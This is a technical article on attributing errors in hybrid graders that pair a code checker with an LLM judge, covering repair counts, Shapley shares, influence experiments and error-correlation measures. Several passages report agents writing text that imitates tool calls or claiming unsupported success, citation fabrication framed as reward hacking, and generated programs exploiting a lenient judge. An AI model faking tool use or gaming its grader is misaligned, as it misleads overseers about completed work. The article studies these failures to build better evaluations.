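The repair figure is an upper limit, since no real judge matches the expert every time. Halving the 48 false accepts that only the judge causes would bring the total from 133 to 109. Starting with the checker may still be reasonable, even though the judge's repair figure is larger. The 45 good outputs that both components reject count toward both repairs, and a looser matching rule in the checker might recover many of them with little work.

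With the same verdicts, the judge is the bigger problem under the rescue rule and the checker under the veto rule. If one component is perfect, the only errors left under the rescue rule are the other's false accepts (80 for the judge, 40 for the checker). Under the veto rule, they are the other's false rejects (90 for the checker, 60 for the judge). A developer choosing what to repair should choose the rule at the same time. A perfect judge under the rescue rule leaves the fewest errors of the four combinations.

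The two confusion matrices are therefore enough to calculate the errors left after a perfect repair, but not the size of the gain.

### The interaction term

Repairing both components under the rescue rule would eliminate all 133 errors. The separate gains of 53 and 93 add up to 146. The interaction term is the gain from both repairs together minus the two separate gains:

133 − 53 − 93 = −13

To see where this number comes from, sort the errors by the repair they need. Let *a* be the number that only a checker repair fixes, *b* the number that only a judge repair fixes, *n* the number that need both, and *e* the number that either would fix. Then:

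- repairing both eliminates *a* + *b* + *n* + *e*
- repairing the checker eliminates *a* + *e*
- repairing the judge eliminates *b* + *e*
- the interaction term is (*a* + *b* + *n* + *e*) − (*a* + *e*) − (*b* + *e*) = *n* − *e*

Here *n* is 32 and *e* is 45, so the term is −13. A negative term means that the separate gains overlap more often than the two repairs depend on each other. Under the veto rule, *n* and *e* swap values, and the term is 137 − 77 − 47 = +13.

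The term is the difference between two counts, so it doesn't show how large either one is. A value of zero could mean that the components share no errors, or that 40 errors need both repairs and another 40 would be fixed by either one. In the first case, the developer can plan the two repairs independently. In the second, repairing only one component leaves the 40 errors that need both. The developer needs the joint table to distinguish these cases, because the before-and-after totals aren't enough.

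### Shapley shares

Developers sometimes want a single share of the errors for each component, with the shares adding up to the total. The gains from repair depend on the order in which the developer makes the repairs. If the checker comes first, it eliminates 53 errors and the judge then eliminates the remaining 80. If the judge comes first, it eliminates 93 and the checker the remaining 40. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each component's gain over all orders:

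- checker: (53 + 40) / 2 = 46.5
- judge: (93 + 80) / 2 = 86.5

The calculation gives each component the errors it causes alone plus half of the 77 shared errors. The shares add up to 133 errors, with 35% assigned to the checker and 65% to the judge.

| Measure under the rescue rule | Checker | Judge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors eliminated by repairing it | 53 | 93 | 146 |
| Total degree of responsibility | 69 | 109 | 178 |
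| Shapley share | 46.5 | 86.5 | 133 |

All three measures attribute 40 more errors to the judge than to the checker. Each measure counts shared errors equally for both components, so the difference comes entirely from the 48 bad outputs that only the judge accepts and the 8 that only the checker accepts.

The Shapley shares don't show which shared errors need both repairs. Each shared error adds one half to both shares, whether it needs both repairs or either one would fix it. If the two counts were swapped, giving 45 shared false accepts and 32 shared false rejects, the shares would still be 46.5 and 86.5, but a perfect judge would leave 53 errors instead of 40. The shares also don't predict how many errors a repair will remove. The judge's share is 86.5, but perfecting the judge removes 93 errors, or 80 if the checker is already perfect.

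Shapley shares can also start from removal, but the developer must then decide how a grader with no components behaves. Under the rescue rule, it would accept nothing and so fail all 600 good outputs. Adding the checker first prevents 470 errors, and adding it second prevents 7, for an average of 238.5. Adding the judge first prevents 460 errors, but adding it second causes 3, for an average of 228.5. By this measure the components look almost equally valuable, because most of the credit is for accepting good outputs that either component would accept. Unlike the repair-based shares, which divide blame for the grader's errors, these shares divide credit for its correct work.

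### Repairs that people carried out by hand

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of repairing a component in a system that writes captions for images. A visual detector lists words that fit an image, a language model turns them into 500 candidate captions without seeing the image, and a reranker picks the caption that fits the image best. In a test on 1,000 images, crowdworkers corrected the output of one component, the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and crowdworkers rated the new captions.

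| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help most, but repairing the reranker helped more. The three repairs gain 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points separately, a total of 27.5, and 29.1 points together. The 1.6-point difference is the net effect of several interactions that can offset one another, so its small size doesn't show that the components are nearly independent.

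Nushi and colleagues found that components sometimes depend strongly on one another in individual cases, which they call entanglement. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. They concluded that they could not separate the three components' contributions to the error. They recommend testing combinations of repairs, since the system may not improve until both entangled components do.

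Some repairs made captions worse. For an image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model gave a bear with glasses a low probability and produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting the detector's list of activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%.

Under the veto and rescue rules, replacing a component's verdict with the expert's cannot make a correct final grade wrong. For a good output, the replacement can only change a rejection to an acceptance, and under either rule that change never turns a pass into a fail. The same argument applies in reverse to bad outputs.

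But developers usually repair a component to meet its own criterion, and that can create new errors in the hybrid's grades. Suppose a bad cancellation report has the right percentages and a wrong explanation. The checker misreads a percentage and rejects the report, while the judge wrongly accepts it. The veto rule fails the report, which is the right grade. Once the developer fixes the code that misread the percentage, the hybrid wrongly passes the report, because the checker's error no longer offsets the judge's.

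A repair's effect also depends on what the repair consists of. To repair the language model's output, workers only deleted captions that were implausible or badly written. The 3% gain therefore measures the value of filtering, and a model that wrote better captions might produce a much larger gain. The reranker's repair was also limited, because for 19.2% of the images most workers found no suitable caption among the ten they could choose from.

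Repairing a grader by hand is simpler than repairing the system Nushi and colleagues studied. They spent $1,850 on the full set of repairs and ratings because each component needed its own correction task. When both components of a hybrid grader return pass or fail, an expert can label each output once, and that label can replace either component's verdict.

### What takes the place of a removed component

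Removing a component gives very different results in *R2E-Gym* than in the constructed example. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent make 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and used verifiers to choose one. One verifier runs tests, some from the project and some written by a trained model. The other is a language model that reads the attempt and estimates the probability that it is correct. The hybrid keeps only the attempts that the language model ranks highest, then chooses the one that passes the most tests, using the language model's score to break ties.

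| Verifier | Problems solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 43.7% |
| Model only | 42.8% |
| Hybrid | 51.0% |

Dropping the model lowers the hybrid's score by 7.3 points and dropping the tests lowers it by 8.2, so both are worth keeping. They have different weaknesses. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated the best-ranked correct attempts from the best-ranked incorrect ones, which left many ties. The model could break ties, but it relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. A version trained to grade from only the final code change scored 37.6%, compared with 42.8% for the original.

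Removal can also isolate parts of a component. The hybrid solves 47.4% of the problems without the generated tests but with the project's own, and 49.8% without the step that discards attempts the model ranks low.

These results don't show which verifier to improve. At least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of the problems, so perfect selection would gain another 13.4 points, but Jain and colleagues don't divide that gap between the verifiers. Perfecting only one might not close it. Even perfect tests couldn't recover a correct attempt that the model had already discarded, and misleading test counts could still favor a wrong attempt among those a perfect model kept.

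SWE-bench Verified uses tests, not experts, to decide whether an attempt is correct. If the verifier's tests and the benchmark's tests miss the same fault, the faulty attempt counts as a success. The measured contribution of the verifier's tests could therefore be smaller than 8.2 points if experts judged the attempts.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows how much the measured effect of removing a component depends on what replaces it. A program looks up each citation in bibliographic databases and labels it real, fabricated or unverifiable. The pipeline accepts every "real" label without review. A model with web search examines the rest and can overturn the program's label in either direction. If the model finds a citation unverifiable, the program's label stands.

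On 50 citations that Naboulsi labeled by hand, the program alone was right 46% of the time and the full pipeline 96%. The pipeline would have been right 88% of the time if its judge had answered "real" to every citation it received, because 88% of the citations were real. So 42 of the 50 points gained by adding the judge come from overturning the program's rejections and doubts indiscriminately, and only 8 from telling real citations from fabricated ones. Those 8 points are four citations, too few to rule out chance (*p* = 0.125).

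A larger check supports the judge more strongly. Naboulsi drew 150 citations from a later set of model outputs, deliberately including more fabricated ones. After weighting for this selection, the pipeline was right 71.9% of the time and the baseline 54.6%, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. The hand labels also show which decisions went wrong:

| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Judge overturns the program and calls the citation real | 43 of 45 |
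| Judge calls the citation fabricated | 48 of 60 |
| Program calls the citation real, without review | 12 of 20 |

The program's unreviewed acceptances were the least reliable of the three. A better judge could not have corrected them, because they were never sent to the judge. An earlier pilot on a different model's output gave little warning of this problem, because the disagreement rate on such acceptances was only 4.3%.

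Naboulsi then sent 6,852 of the program's acceptances to the judge, which labeled 26.8% of them fabricated. This changed the design as well as the labels, since the judge could now reject answers the program had accepted. The correction is imperfect, because only 80% of the judge's "fabricated" verdicts were right in the hand check. Naboulsi assigned all the hand labels, so there is no measure of how often a second expert would disagree.

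### Attribution without expert verdicts

Repair needs expert verdicts, but *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) proposes a statistical method for systems of several neural networks that needs no correct answers. The method changes an input in a way that should not matter, such as adding fog to a photograph, and compares each component's output before and after. A metamorphic relation specifies what must stay the same. For an object detector, for example, the objects found in the foggy image must be a subset of those found in the clear one, with the same labels and nearly the same positions.

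A component deviates when it breaks its relation, and the system fails when at least one component deviates. The failure contribution of component *i*, written FC*ᵢ*, is the share of system failures in which that component deviated. Dividing by the sum over all components gives its attribution score:

α*ᵢ* = FC*ᵢ* / (FC₁ + FC₂ + … + FC*ₘ*)

A developer could apply this to a hybrid grader by rewriting each output without changing its quality, for example by turning "3 hours" into "180 minutes" or moving a paragraph, and recording which component's verdict changes. This would soon expose a checker with a narrow matching rule. But the method only detects inconsistent verdicts, so it would miss the error of a judge that accepts a badly reasoned report however it is worded.

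The attribution score also ignores the combination rule. The system counts as having failed whenever a component deviates, so restricting the count to system failures excludes no deviations. The score is each component's share of all deviations, apart from an adjustment for components that run in only one of the two versions. If we counted errors instead of deviations in the constructed example, the checker would get 130/270, or 48%, and the judge 52%. These figures come from the two separate confusion matrices and are the same for both rules, whereas the judge's Shapley share is 65% under the rescue rule and 39% under the veto rule.

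Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their traces record observed dependencies, not true causal ones, and that the relations may be incomplete. In one test, they used the stability of three image classifiers to estimate their accuracy, and each estimate was within two percentage points of the true value. This result supports using the method to estimate the reliability of separate components. It is weaker evidence that the method can attribute system failures, because the classifiers did not depend on one another.

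A developer could adapt the method by counting a failure only when rewording flips the hybrid's final grade, then restoring one component's original verdict at a time to see whether the original grade returns. This would apply the but-for test to instability and account for the combination rule. It could help experts focus their limited time on outputs whose grades depend on wording, but they would still have to find the errors that remain after every rewording.

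## When one component changes the other's verdict

People use "interaction" to mean three different things in a hybrid grader. The first is the effect of the combination rule, which the interaction term from the previous section measures. This effect exists even if neither component receives the other's output. The second is correlation, where the checker and the judge grade separately but tend to fail on the same outputs, perhaps because an unusual format causes errors in both. The third is influence, where one component's output changes the other's verdict.

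Correlation and influence can produce the same shared errors but need different fixes. If the judge fails on the same outputs as the checker even without the checker's result in its input, hiding that result won't help, and the developer needs a judge with different weaknesses. If the judge fails because it relied on a wrong test result, changing its input may be enough.

### Routes of influence

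A checker can most directly change a judge's verdict when the judge reads the test result. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system in which judges receive a test that failed on a code change, along with the failure message and execution trace, and decide whether the change in behavior was unexpected. They could not do this without seeing the result, because the failure is what they assess.

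The judge can also change the checker's verdict. Suppose the judge extracts the percentages from a cancellation report and the checker compares them with the records. If the judge reads "one customer in eight" as 8%, the checker rejects a correct report. The log shows a false reject by the checker, although the checker correctly compared the number it received. To find the source of the error, the developer can have a person extract the percentages, then rerun the checker on them.

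Code sometimes prepares the judge's evidence. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes a program that matched an agent's tool calls to their results but looked for calls only in the assistant's messages. It missed calls recorded elsewhere and flagged all 40 of their results as unmatched. A judge that relied on those flags could mark down an agent that had done nothing wrong.

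Code can also determine which criteria the judge may score. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to grade the language models behind telephone agents. Where the scenario data or the checker's results settle whether a criterion applies, the judge must follow the code's result. Criteria that don't apply drop out of the score, so the judge cannot restore one that the code excludes by mistake.

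A model may also write the checker's tests with the solution in its input, so the solution influences the tests used to check it. If one model both writes the tests and judges the solution, its tests and judgment can share a mistake even when it produces each without access to the other.

### Hidden, shown and reversed results

A developer can measure how the checker's result affects the judge by having the judge grade the same outputs under three conditions. The judge sees no checker result in the first, the actual result in the second, and the opposite result in the third. The expert verdicts and the rest of the prompt stay the same, so any difference in the judge's verdicts beyond ordinary variation between runs comes from the displayed result.

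The following figures are hypothetical. Those for the hidden arm come from the joint error table for the 1,000 outputs. In the other two arms, the judge is assumed to switch to the displayed result in about a third of the cases where its own verdict would differ.

| Judge's errors | Hidden | Shown | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 870 outputs the checker grades correctly | 63 | 42 | 332 |
| On the 130 outputs the checker grades wrongly | 77 | 95 | 51 |
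| Total | 140 | 137 | 383 |
| False-reject rate | 10% | 11.7% | 35% |
| False-accept rate | 20% | 16.8% | 43.3% |

Showing the judge the true result changes 39 of its verdicts. The judge corrects 21 errors and makes 18 new ones, so the net drop of three errors understates the result's influence. All 18 new errors are on outputs that the checker also gets wrong, so shared errors rise from 77 to 95.

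The reversed arm exposes this dependence because the displayed result is usually wrong there. Without that arm, copying the checker can look like good judgment. A judge that always copied the checker would make 130 errors in the shown arm, ten fewer than it makes alone, but 870 in the reversed arm. *The Silent Judge* (2025) uses a similar measure, the verdict shift rate, defined as the share of verdicts that flip when the cues attached to two responses are swapped. The constructed judge changes 334 of its 1,000 verdicts between the shown and reversed arms.

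A judge can be right to follow the checker, which is correct 87% of the time. But a judge that tests the checker's result against the output should follow correct results more often than wrong ones. In the shown arm, the constructed judge changes 21 of its 63 wrong verdicts when the checker is right, and 18 of its 53 correct verdicts when the checker is wrong. Both rates are about a third, so they give no evidence that the judge tests the result against the output.

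Because a judge's verdicts vary between runs, the developer should run the hidden arm twice to measure that variation and compare the other arms against it. The added text may also affect the verdict regardless of the result it reports. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) accounts for this with three conditions: no added information, a statement that the text is a revision, and the same statement with a previous score. Reversing a full test log is harder than changing "pass" to "fail", because a false failure needs a plausible error message. Using a short result line in every arm avoids this problem, but the findings may not apply to judges that read full logs.

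### Why removal doesn't isolate influence

Suppose the hybrid uses the rescue rule, gives the judge the checker's result, and makes 132 errors. If the developer removes the checker and reruns the judge, the total rises to 140. Five of the eight additional errors come from losing the checker's vote, because the judge would make 137 errors if it still received the checker's results but decided alone. The other three come from the judge no longer receiving those results. An ordinary removal study reports only the totals of 132 and 140, so it cannot separate the two effects.

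Removing the checker from stored verdicts is even less informative. Another judge could have reached the same verdicts without seeing the checker's results, because it had the same weaknesses as the checker. The two joint error tables would be identical, and removing the checker would give 137 errors in both cases.

The checker's influence on the judge also changes how many errors a repair removes. The repair calculation in the previous section uses stored verdicts, so it predicts that a perfect checker would leave the judge's 67 false accepts. But with a perfect checker, the judge would always see the correct result. For bad outputs that the checker already rejects, the judge sees the correct result in the shown arm and falsely accepts 32. For those that the checker wrongly accepts, it sees the correct result in the reversed arm and falsely accepts 21. So the repaired hybrid would make 53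 errors. After repairing one component, the developer has to rerun any component that reads its output.

### Do judges follow what they see?

A judge can follow a false cue even when it has checked the facts itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an agent that migrated a database. Two judges each confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The one that had also received a false pre-screening note failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. This single case doesn't show how often that happens.

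Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured a related tendency in 14 models by corrupting the results they received from web searches, another model and a code executor. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the false results from each tool, and 68% of those from web search. Some questioned a result in their reasoning, or stated the correct answer, before adopting the false one. The models were solving tasks rather than grading, so the rates may not apply to judges.

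Some judges don't always follow the information they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges often rejected answers that matched the wrong reference, especially when it conflicted strongly with what they had learned in training. With unfamiliar code, a judge may have less prior knowledge that contradicts a wrong test result, so the result could mislead it more easily.

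The experiment closest to the three arms is in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which gave judges true, flipped and placebo labels and scored how far their verdicts moved toward the label. With a baseline prompt, the scores were 1.00 for true labels and close to 0 for flipped ones. The score for true labels is hard to interpret, since a judge that ignored the labels and graded correctly would also agree with them. Under the SCoT prompting protocol, some models still scored low on flipped labels, but Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1. The label's influence therefore has to be measured for each judge and prompt.

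### Tests written after the solution

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tested whether faulty code affects the tests that a model writes for it. Five models wrote solutions to Python problems. From the solutions to each problem that ran but gave some wrong results, the researchers kept the one that failed the fewest reference tests. A model then wrote tests either in a conversation that already contained the faulty solution as its own earlier answer, or in a new conversation with only the task description.

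A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty solution and passed on the correct one. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently. The gap ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini. Because the same models wrote the tests in both settings, the gap comes from seeing the code rather than from the models' shared misconceptions.

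The models seem to have relied on the code more than on the description. Given both, they detected barely more faults than when given only the code. Asking them to reason step by step, summarize the code or verify their tests didn't raise detection to the level they reached with the description alone. More tests didn't help either. With the self-verification prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests but detected fewer faults than it did with the 4,374 tests it wrote from the description alone.

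The likely cause is that the tests' expected results were wrong. Tests written from the description alone often exercised faulty behavior less frequently than the others, but they detected more faults. This suggests that the other tests often ran the faulty code and treated its output as correct. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the expected results directly, so this explanation is an inference.

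Independent tests still missed three quarters of the faults. Some of these misses may reflect misconceptions that the test writer shares with whoever wrote the code, but the researchers deliberately selected faults that were hard to detect, so the figure doesn't show how many do. The study also included only faulty solutions, so it didn't measure how often each kind of test rejects correct code.

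In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied models that check their own work. On 200 programming-contest problems, the models' solutions passed the models' own tests up to 40% more often than the official tests. The difference was at most 5% when the models chose only the inputs and a correct solution supplied the expected results, so the expected results were again the weak point. When the models judged test cases they had written, they mostly erred by calling wrong ones correct.

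Hiding the test results from the judge would not remove such errors, since the tests and the judgment come from the same model. Using different models may help. Zhang and colleagues found that merging tests from several models made the tests better at catching wrong solutions.

### Judges that answer first

The output under review can influence the judge as well as the tests. Commit-first judging is meant to prevent this by having the judge solve the task and commit to an answer before it sees the candidate, then accept the candidate only if the two match. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, cites measurements by Zhou in which a judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it reasoned step by step with the candidate in view, and 1.2% with commit-first judging. Gozel also examined 24 default judge configurations in eight evaluation frameworks and found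 that none used commit-first judging and nine used the step-by-step method.

Gozel also tested the method in a hybrid grader that took half of its score from visible unit tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Another model wrote 96 programs per run, and the best-scoring programs served as examples for the next batch. Gozel counted a program as a false accept if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests. Even a program that passed every visible test needed at least 0.6 from the judge to reach 0.8, so a lower judge score could have prevented any of these false accepts.

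| Task (two runs each) | False accepts with the default judge | False accepts with commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the interval task, the programs merged intervals that did not touch, and no visible test revealed the fault. The default judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. The commit-first judge wrote a correct solution, and the false accepts disappeared.

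On the duration task, the commit-first judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed input, so candidates with the same fault could match it. In one run, the programs' average score on the hidden tests settled at 0.667, the same score as the judge's solution.

Developers can check for this risk by asking the judge to solve the task several times and running hidden tests on its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none, so its success on the interval task may have depended partly on which answer it happened to commit to. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task in all three attempts and allowed only 4 false accepts as a default judge.

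Gozel's evidence comes from four small tasks, two of which showed no such errors. However, *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found a similar pattern. Judges that answered the question themselves before grading were more accurate when their own answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

A developer could adapt the method to the checker's result by having the judge record a verdict, then see the result and give a second verdict. Every output would then have one verdict given without the result and one given with it. But the judge might repeat its first verdict to stay consistent, so separate runs would measure the result's influence more reliably.

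### Should the judge see execution evidence?

A judge that doesn't know what actually ran can mistake a plausible account for completed work. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, audited scores from a benchmark of 233 agent tasks. A judge contributed to 4,096 of the scores, either alone or in a hybrid. Fixed rules flagged 182 positive scores with weak evidence of execution, and a second model reviewed the full records. It found 143 of them unsupported:

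- In 86 cases, the agent had repeated itself until it ran out of context.
- In 26, the judge had credited the agent with an answer that appeared only in the rubric.
- In 20, the agent had written text that resembled a tool call but had not called the tool.
- The other 11 involved malformed output or runs that timed out.

In one case, the agent wrote a correct answer inside text that looked like a command to save a file, and the judge gave full credit even though no file existed.

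The 143 cases are 3.5% of the scores, but this isn't the judge's error rate. The audit covered only unsupported positive scores that its rules could flag, so it missed all false rejects and any convincing false accepts. Liu and colleagues also compared 100 scores with those of human experts. The average error was 0.098 before the audit and 0.049 after, a total reduction of 4.9 points across the sample. One correction can remove at most one point, so as few as five corrections could account for the reduction.

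If an agent only writes text that imitates a tool call, a list of the tools that actually ran would show that the call never happened. *ToolFailBench* (2026) gives its judge such a list and tells it that an empty list means no tool was called, whatever the answer claims. But material given to the judge can also mislead it. In the 26 rubric errors, the judge attributed some of the material it had received to the agent.

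Mishra and colleagues try to give a model judge the code's evidence without its conclusions. Code first checks the agent's tool calls, including their arguments and order. The judge then assesses matters such as whether the caller consented. It receives the facts the code established, but not the code's verdicts or the importance of each check, and it cannot change the code's findings. Another judge rates the conversation without seeing the intended outcome or any task score. Code also verifies that every message or tool event the judges cite exists. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how agents check their own programs, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its judges see whether the results match the reference, but not the raw output values.

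To test their graders, Mishra and colleagues made nine pairs of calls that differed in one planted defect. The code and the task judge gave all 36 expected labels on the four task-related pairs. For example, when an agent claimed a success that the tool results contradicted, the task judge marked the claim as unsupported. The conversation judge lowered the relevant rating in the other five pairs. These tests show that the graders respond to clear defects, but no blinded human ratings exist for the benchmark.

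Removing the verdicts may also fail to prevent copying. If the facts show that an agent booked the wrong date, the judge can easily infer that the check failed. If the code recorded the date incorrectly, the judge receives the same false fact with or without the verdict.

None of these studies ran the hidden, shown and reversed arms on a hybrid grader and compared the results with expert verdicts. Konstantinou and colleagues measured influence on tests, Gozel changed how the judge used the candidate, and Mishra and colleagues did not compare their judge with one that sees the code's verdicts. The experiment would need three judge calls per output but no additional expert labels, because all three arms can use the same expert verdict.

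## Measuring how correlated checker and judge errors are

A checker and a judge can fail on the same outputs even when neither receives the other's result. Their agreement rate is a poor measure of how strongly their errors are correlated, because two accurate graders agree mostly when both are right.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

In the constructed example, the checker and the judge both accept 527 of the 1,000 outputs and both reject 357, so they agree on 88.4%. Both are right on 807 of those 884 outputs. If they were right on every output, they would agree 100% of the time and share no errors.

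Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The checker accepts 55% of the outputs and the judge 62%. If they accepted outputs at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.55 × 0.62 + 0.45 × 0.38 = 51.2% of them. They actually agree on 88.4%, so kappa is (0.884 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.76. But kappa can be well above zero even when the two graders' errors are uncorrelated, because the graders don't accept outputs at random. If the checker and the judge kept their error rates but made their mistakes independently, they would still agree on 76.4% of outputs, and kappa would be 0.52.

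If the developer also knows how many errors each component made, they can use the number of disagreements to calculate how many errors the components share. When two pass/fail verdicts disagree, exactly one is wrong, so each disagreement adds one error to the combined total, while each shared error adds two. The example has 116 disagreements and 130 + 140 = 270 errors, so (270 − 116) / 2 = 77 errors are shared. Without expert verdicts, the developer doesn't know the total of 270 and can't tell how many of the 884 agreements are shared errors.

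### Covariance and phi

The developer should measure correlation separately among good and bad outputs, because pooling them can create a correlation that exists in neither class. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 30% of good outputs and wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones, a judge wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs and wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones, and their errors are independent within each class. Among 600 good and 400 bad outputs, the checker would make 200 errors and the judge 150, and they would share 15. A pooled calculation would predict 30 shared errors from those totals, so the errors would look negatively correlated. This happens only because the checker errs mostly on good outputs and the judge mostly on bad ones.

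Medical statisticians face the same problem when they give two tests to the same patients. Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad (2024), in *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio*, use a model that Vacek published in 1985. Let *a* be the checker's error rate within one class and *b* the judge's. The model adds one number, the conditional covariance ε, to the probabilities expected under independence:

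- both wrong: *ab* + ε
- only the checker wrong: *a*(1 − *b*) − ε
- only the judge wrong: (1 − *a*)*b* − ε
- both right: (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + ε

Among the 600 good outputs in the example, the error rates are 0.15 and 0.10, so independent graders would both be wrong on 1.5% of them. The actual share is 45/600, or 7.5%, so ε is 0.06. Among the 400 bad outputs, the error rates are 0.10 and 0.20. Independent graders would both be wrong on 2%, but the actual share is 8%, so ε is again 0.06.

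The phi coefficient puts ε on the scale of an ordinary correlation:

φ = ε / √(*a*(1 − *a*) · *b*(1 − *b*))

This gives 0.56 among good outputs and 0.50 among bad ones. A developer would get the same values by marking each component's errors with 1 and its correct verdicts with 0, then correlating the two columns.

Phi can reach 1 only if both components have the same error rate. The judge accepts 80 bad outputs and the checker accepts 40, so the checker must reject at least 40 of the bad outputs that the judge accepts. Even if the judge accepted every bad output that the checker accepts, phi would be only 0.67. For good outputs, the maximum is 0.79. In general, if *a* is the smaller error rate and *b* the larger, the maximum is √(*a*(1 − *b*) / (*b*(1 − *a*))). This follows from Vacek's model because the probability that only one component is wrong can't be negative, which limits how large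 ε can be.

Phi is higher among good outputs, but as a share of its ceiling it is higher among bad outputs (75%, compared with 71% among good outputs). A developer who reads a phi of 0.50 as if its maximum were 1 would underestimate how much of the possible overlap has occurred.

Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad assume that ε is never negative. A checker's and a judge's errors could be negatively correlated, but only slightly when error rates are low. If the two shared no errors, phi in the example would be −0.14 among good outputs and −0.17 among bad ones.

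### Odds ratios and chance-adjusted overlap

The odds ratio, which has no upper limit, divides the odds that the judge is wrong when the checker is wrong by the odds that the judge is wrong when the checker is right. Among good outputs, when the checker is wrong, the judge is wrong on 45 outputs and right on 45, so the odds are 1. When the checker is right, the judge is wrong on 15 and right on 495, so the odds are 1/33. The odds ratio is therefore 33. Among bad outputs, it is (32/8) / (48/312) = 26.

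An odds ratio of 1 means independence whatever the error rates, so the odds ratio is useful for comparing a pair with similar error rates to a pair with very different ones. But it becomes infinite when one component errs only on outputs where the other also errs. If the judge accepted all 40 of the checker's false accepts instead of 32, the odds ratio would jump from 26 to infinity, while phi would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. With few expert labels, a single output can determine whether the odds ratio is finite.

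*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) proposes Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, a measure of how similar language models are based on the overlap in their mistakes. A developer can apply the same idea to pass/fail verdicts by computing kappa on the errors instead of the verdicts. The observed agreement is still 88.4%, because two verdicts agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is now calculated from the error rates, which accounts for the fact that accurate graders usually agree. It is 0.87 × 0.86 + 0.13 × 0.14 = 76.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.50, well below the 0.76 for the verdicts.

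| | Good outputs | Bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 45 of 600 | 32 of 400 |
| Expected if errors were independent | 9 | 8 |
| Conditional covariance ε | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Phi | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Ceiling of phi | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Odds ratio | 33 | 26 |
| Chance-adjusted error overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The developer needs the counts or the covariance to predict how many errors a combination will make. The other measures are for comparing pairs of graders.

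Goel and colleagues also found that model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A judge's false accepts, and their correlation with the checker's, can therefore depend on which system wrote the outputs. A phi measured on one system's outputs may not hold for another's.

Mistakes in the expert verdicts also raise all these measures. If the expert wrongly calls a good output bad and both components rightly accept it, the table records a shared error. Suppose the checker and the judge kept the same error rates but made independent mistakes, and so truly shared 17 errors. If the expert mislabeled 20 of the 1,000 outputs at random, the table would show about 15 more shared errors.

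### Common difficulty

Software engineers studied correlated failures long before language models existed. In multiversion programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' results. This works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* by running 27 versions, written by students at two universities, on a million inputs each. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and as many as eight failed on some of them. Joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

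The students had worked separately, so copying couldn't explain the result. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already shown why separate work isn't enough. They define a difficulty function θ(*x*), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. For a given input, two versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, that gives:

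P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Suppose each version fails 10% of the time on a tenth of the inputs and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs overall, and if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.01%. The actual rate is 0.1%, ten times as high.

Difficulty alone could explain every shared error in the constructed example. Suppose a fifth of the outputs in each class are hard to grade, perhaps because they use an unusual format:

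| Outputs | Number | Checker's errors | Judge's errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, hard | 120 | 90 | 60 | 45 |
| Good, ordinary | 480 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, hard | 80 | 40 | 64 | 32 |
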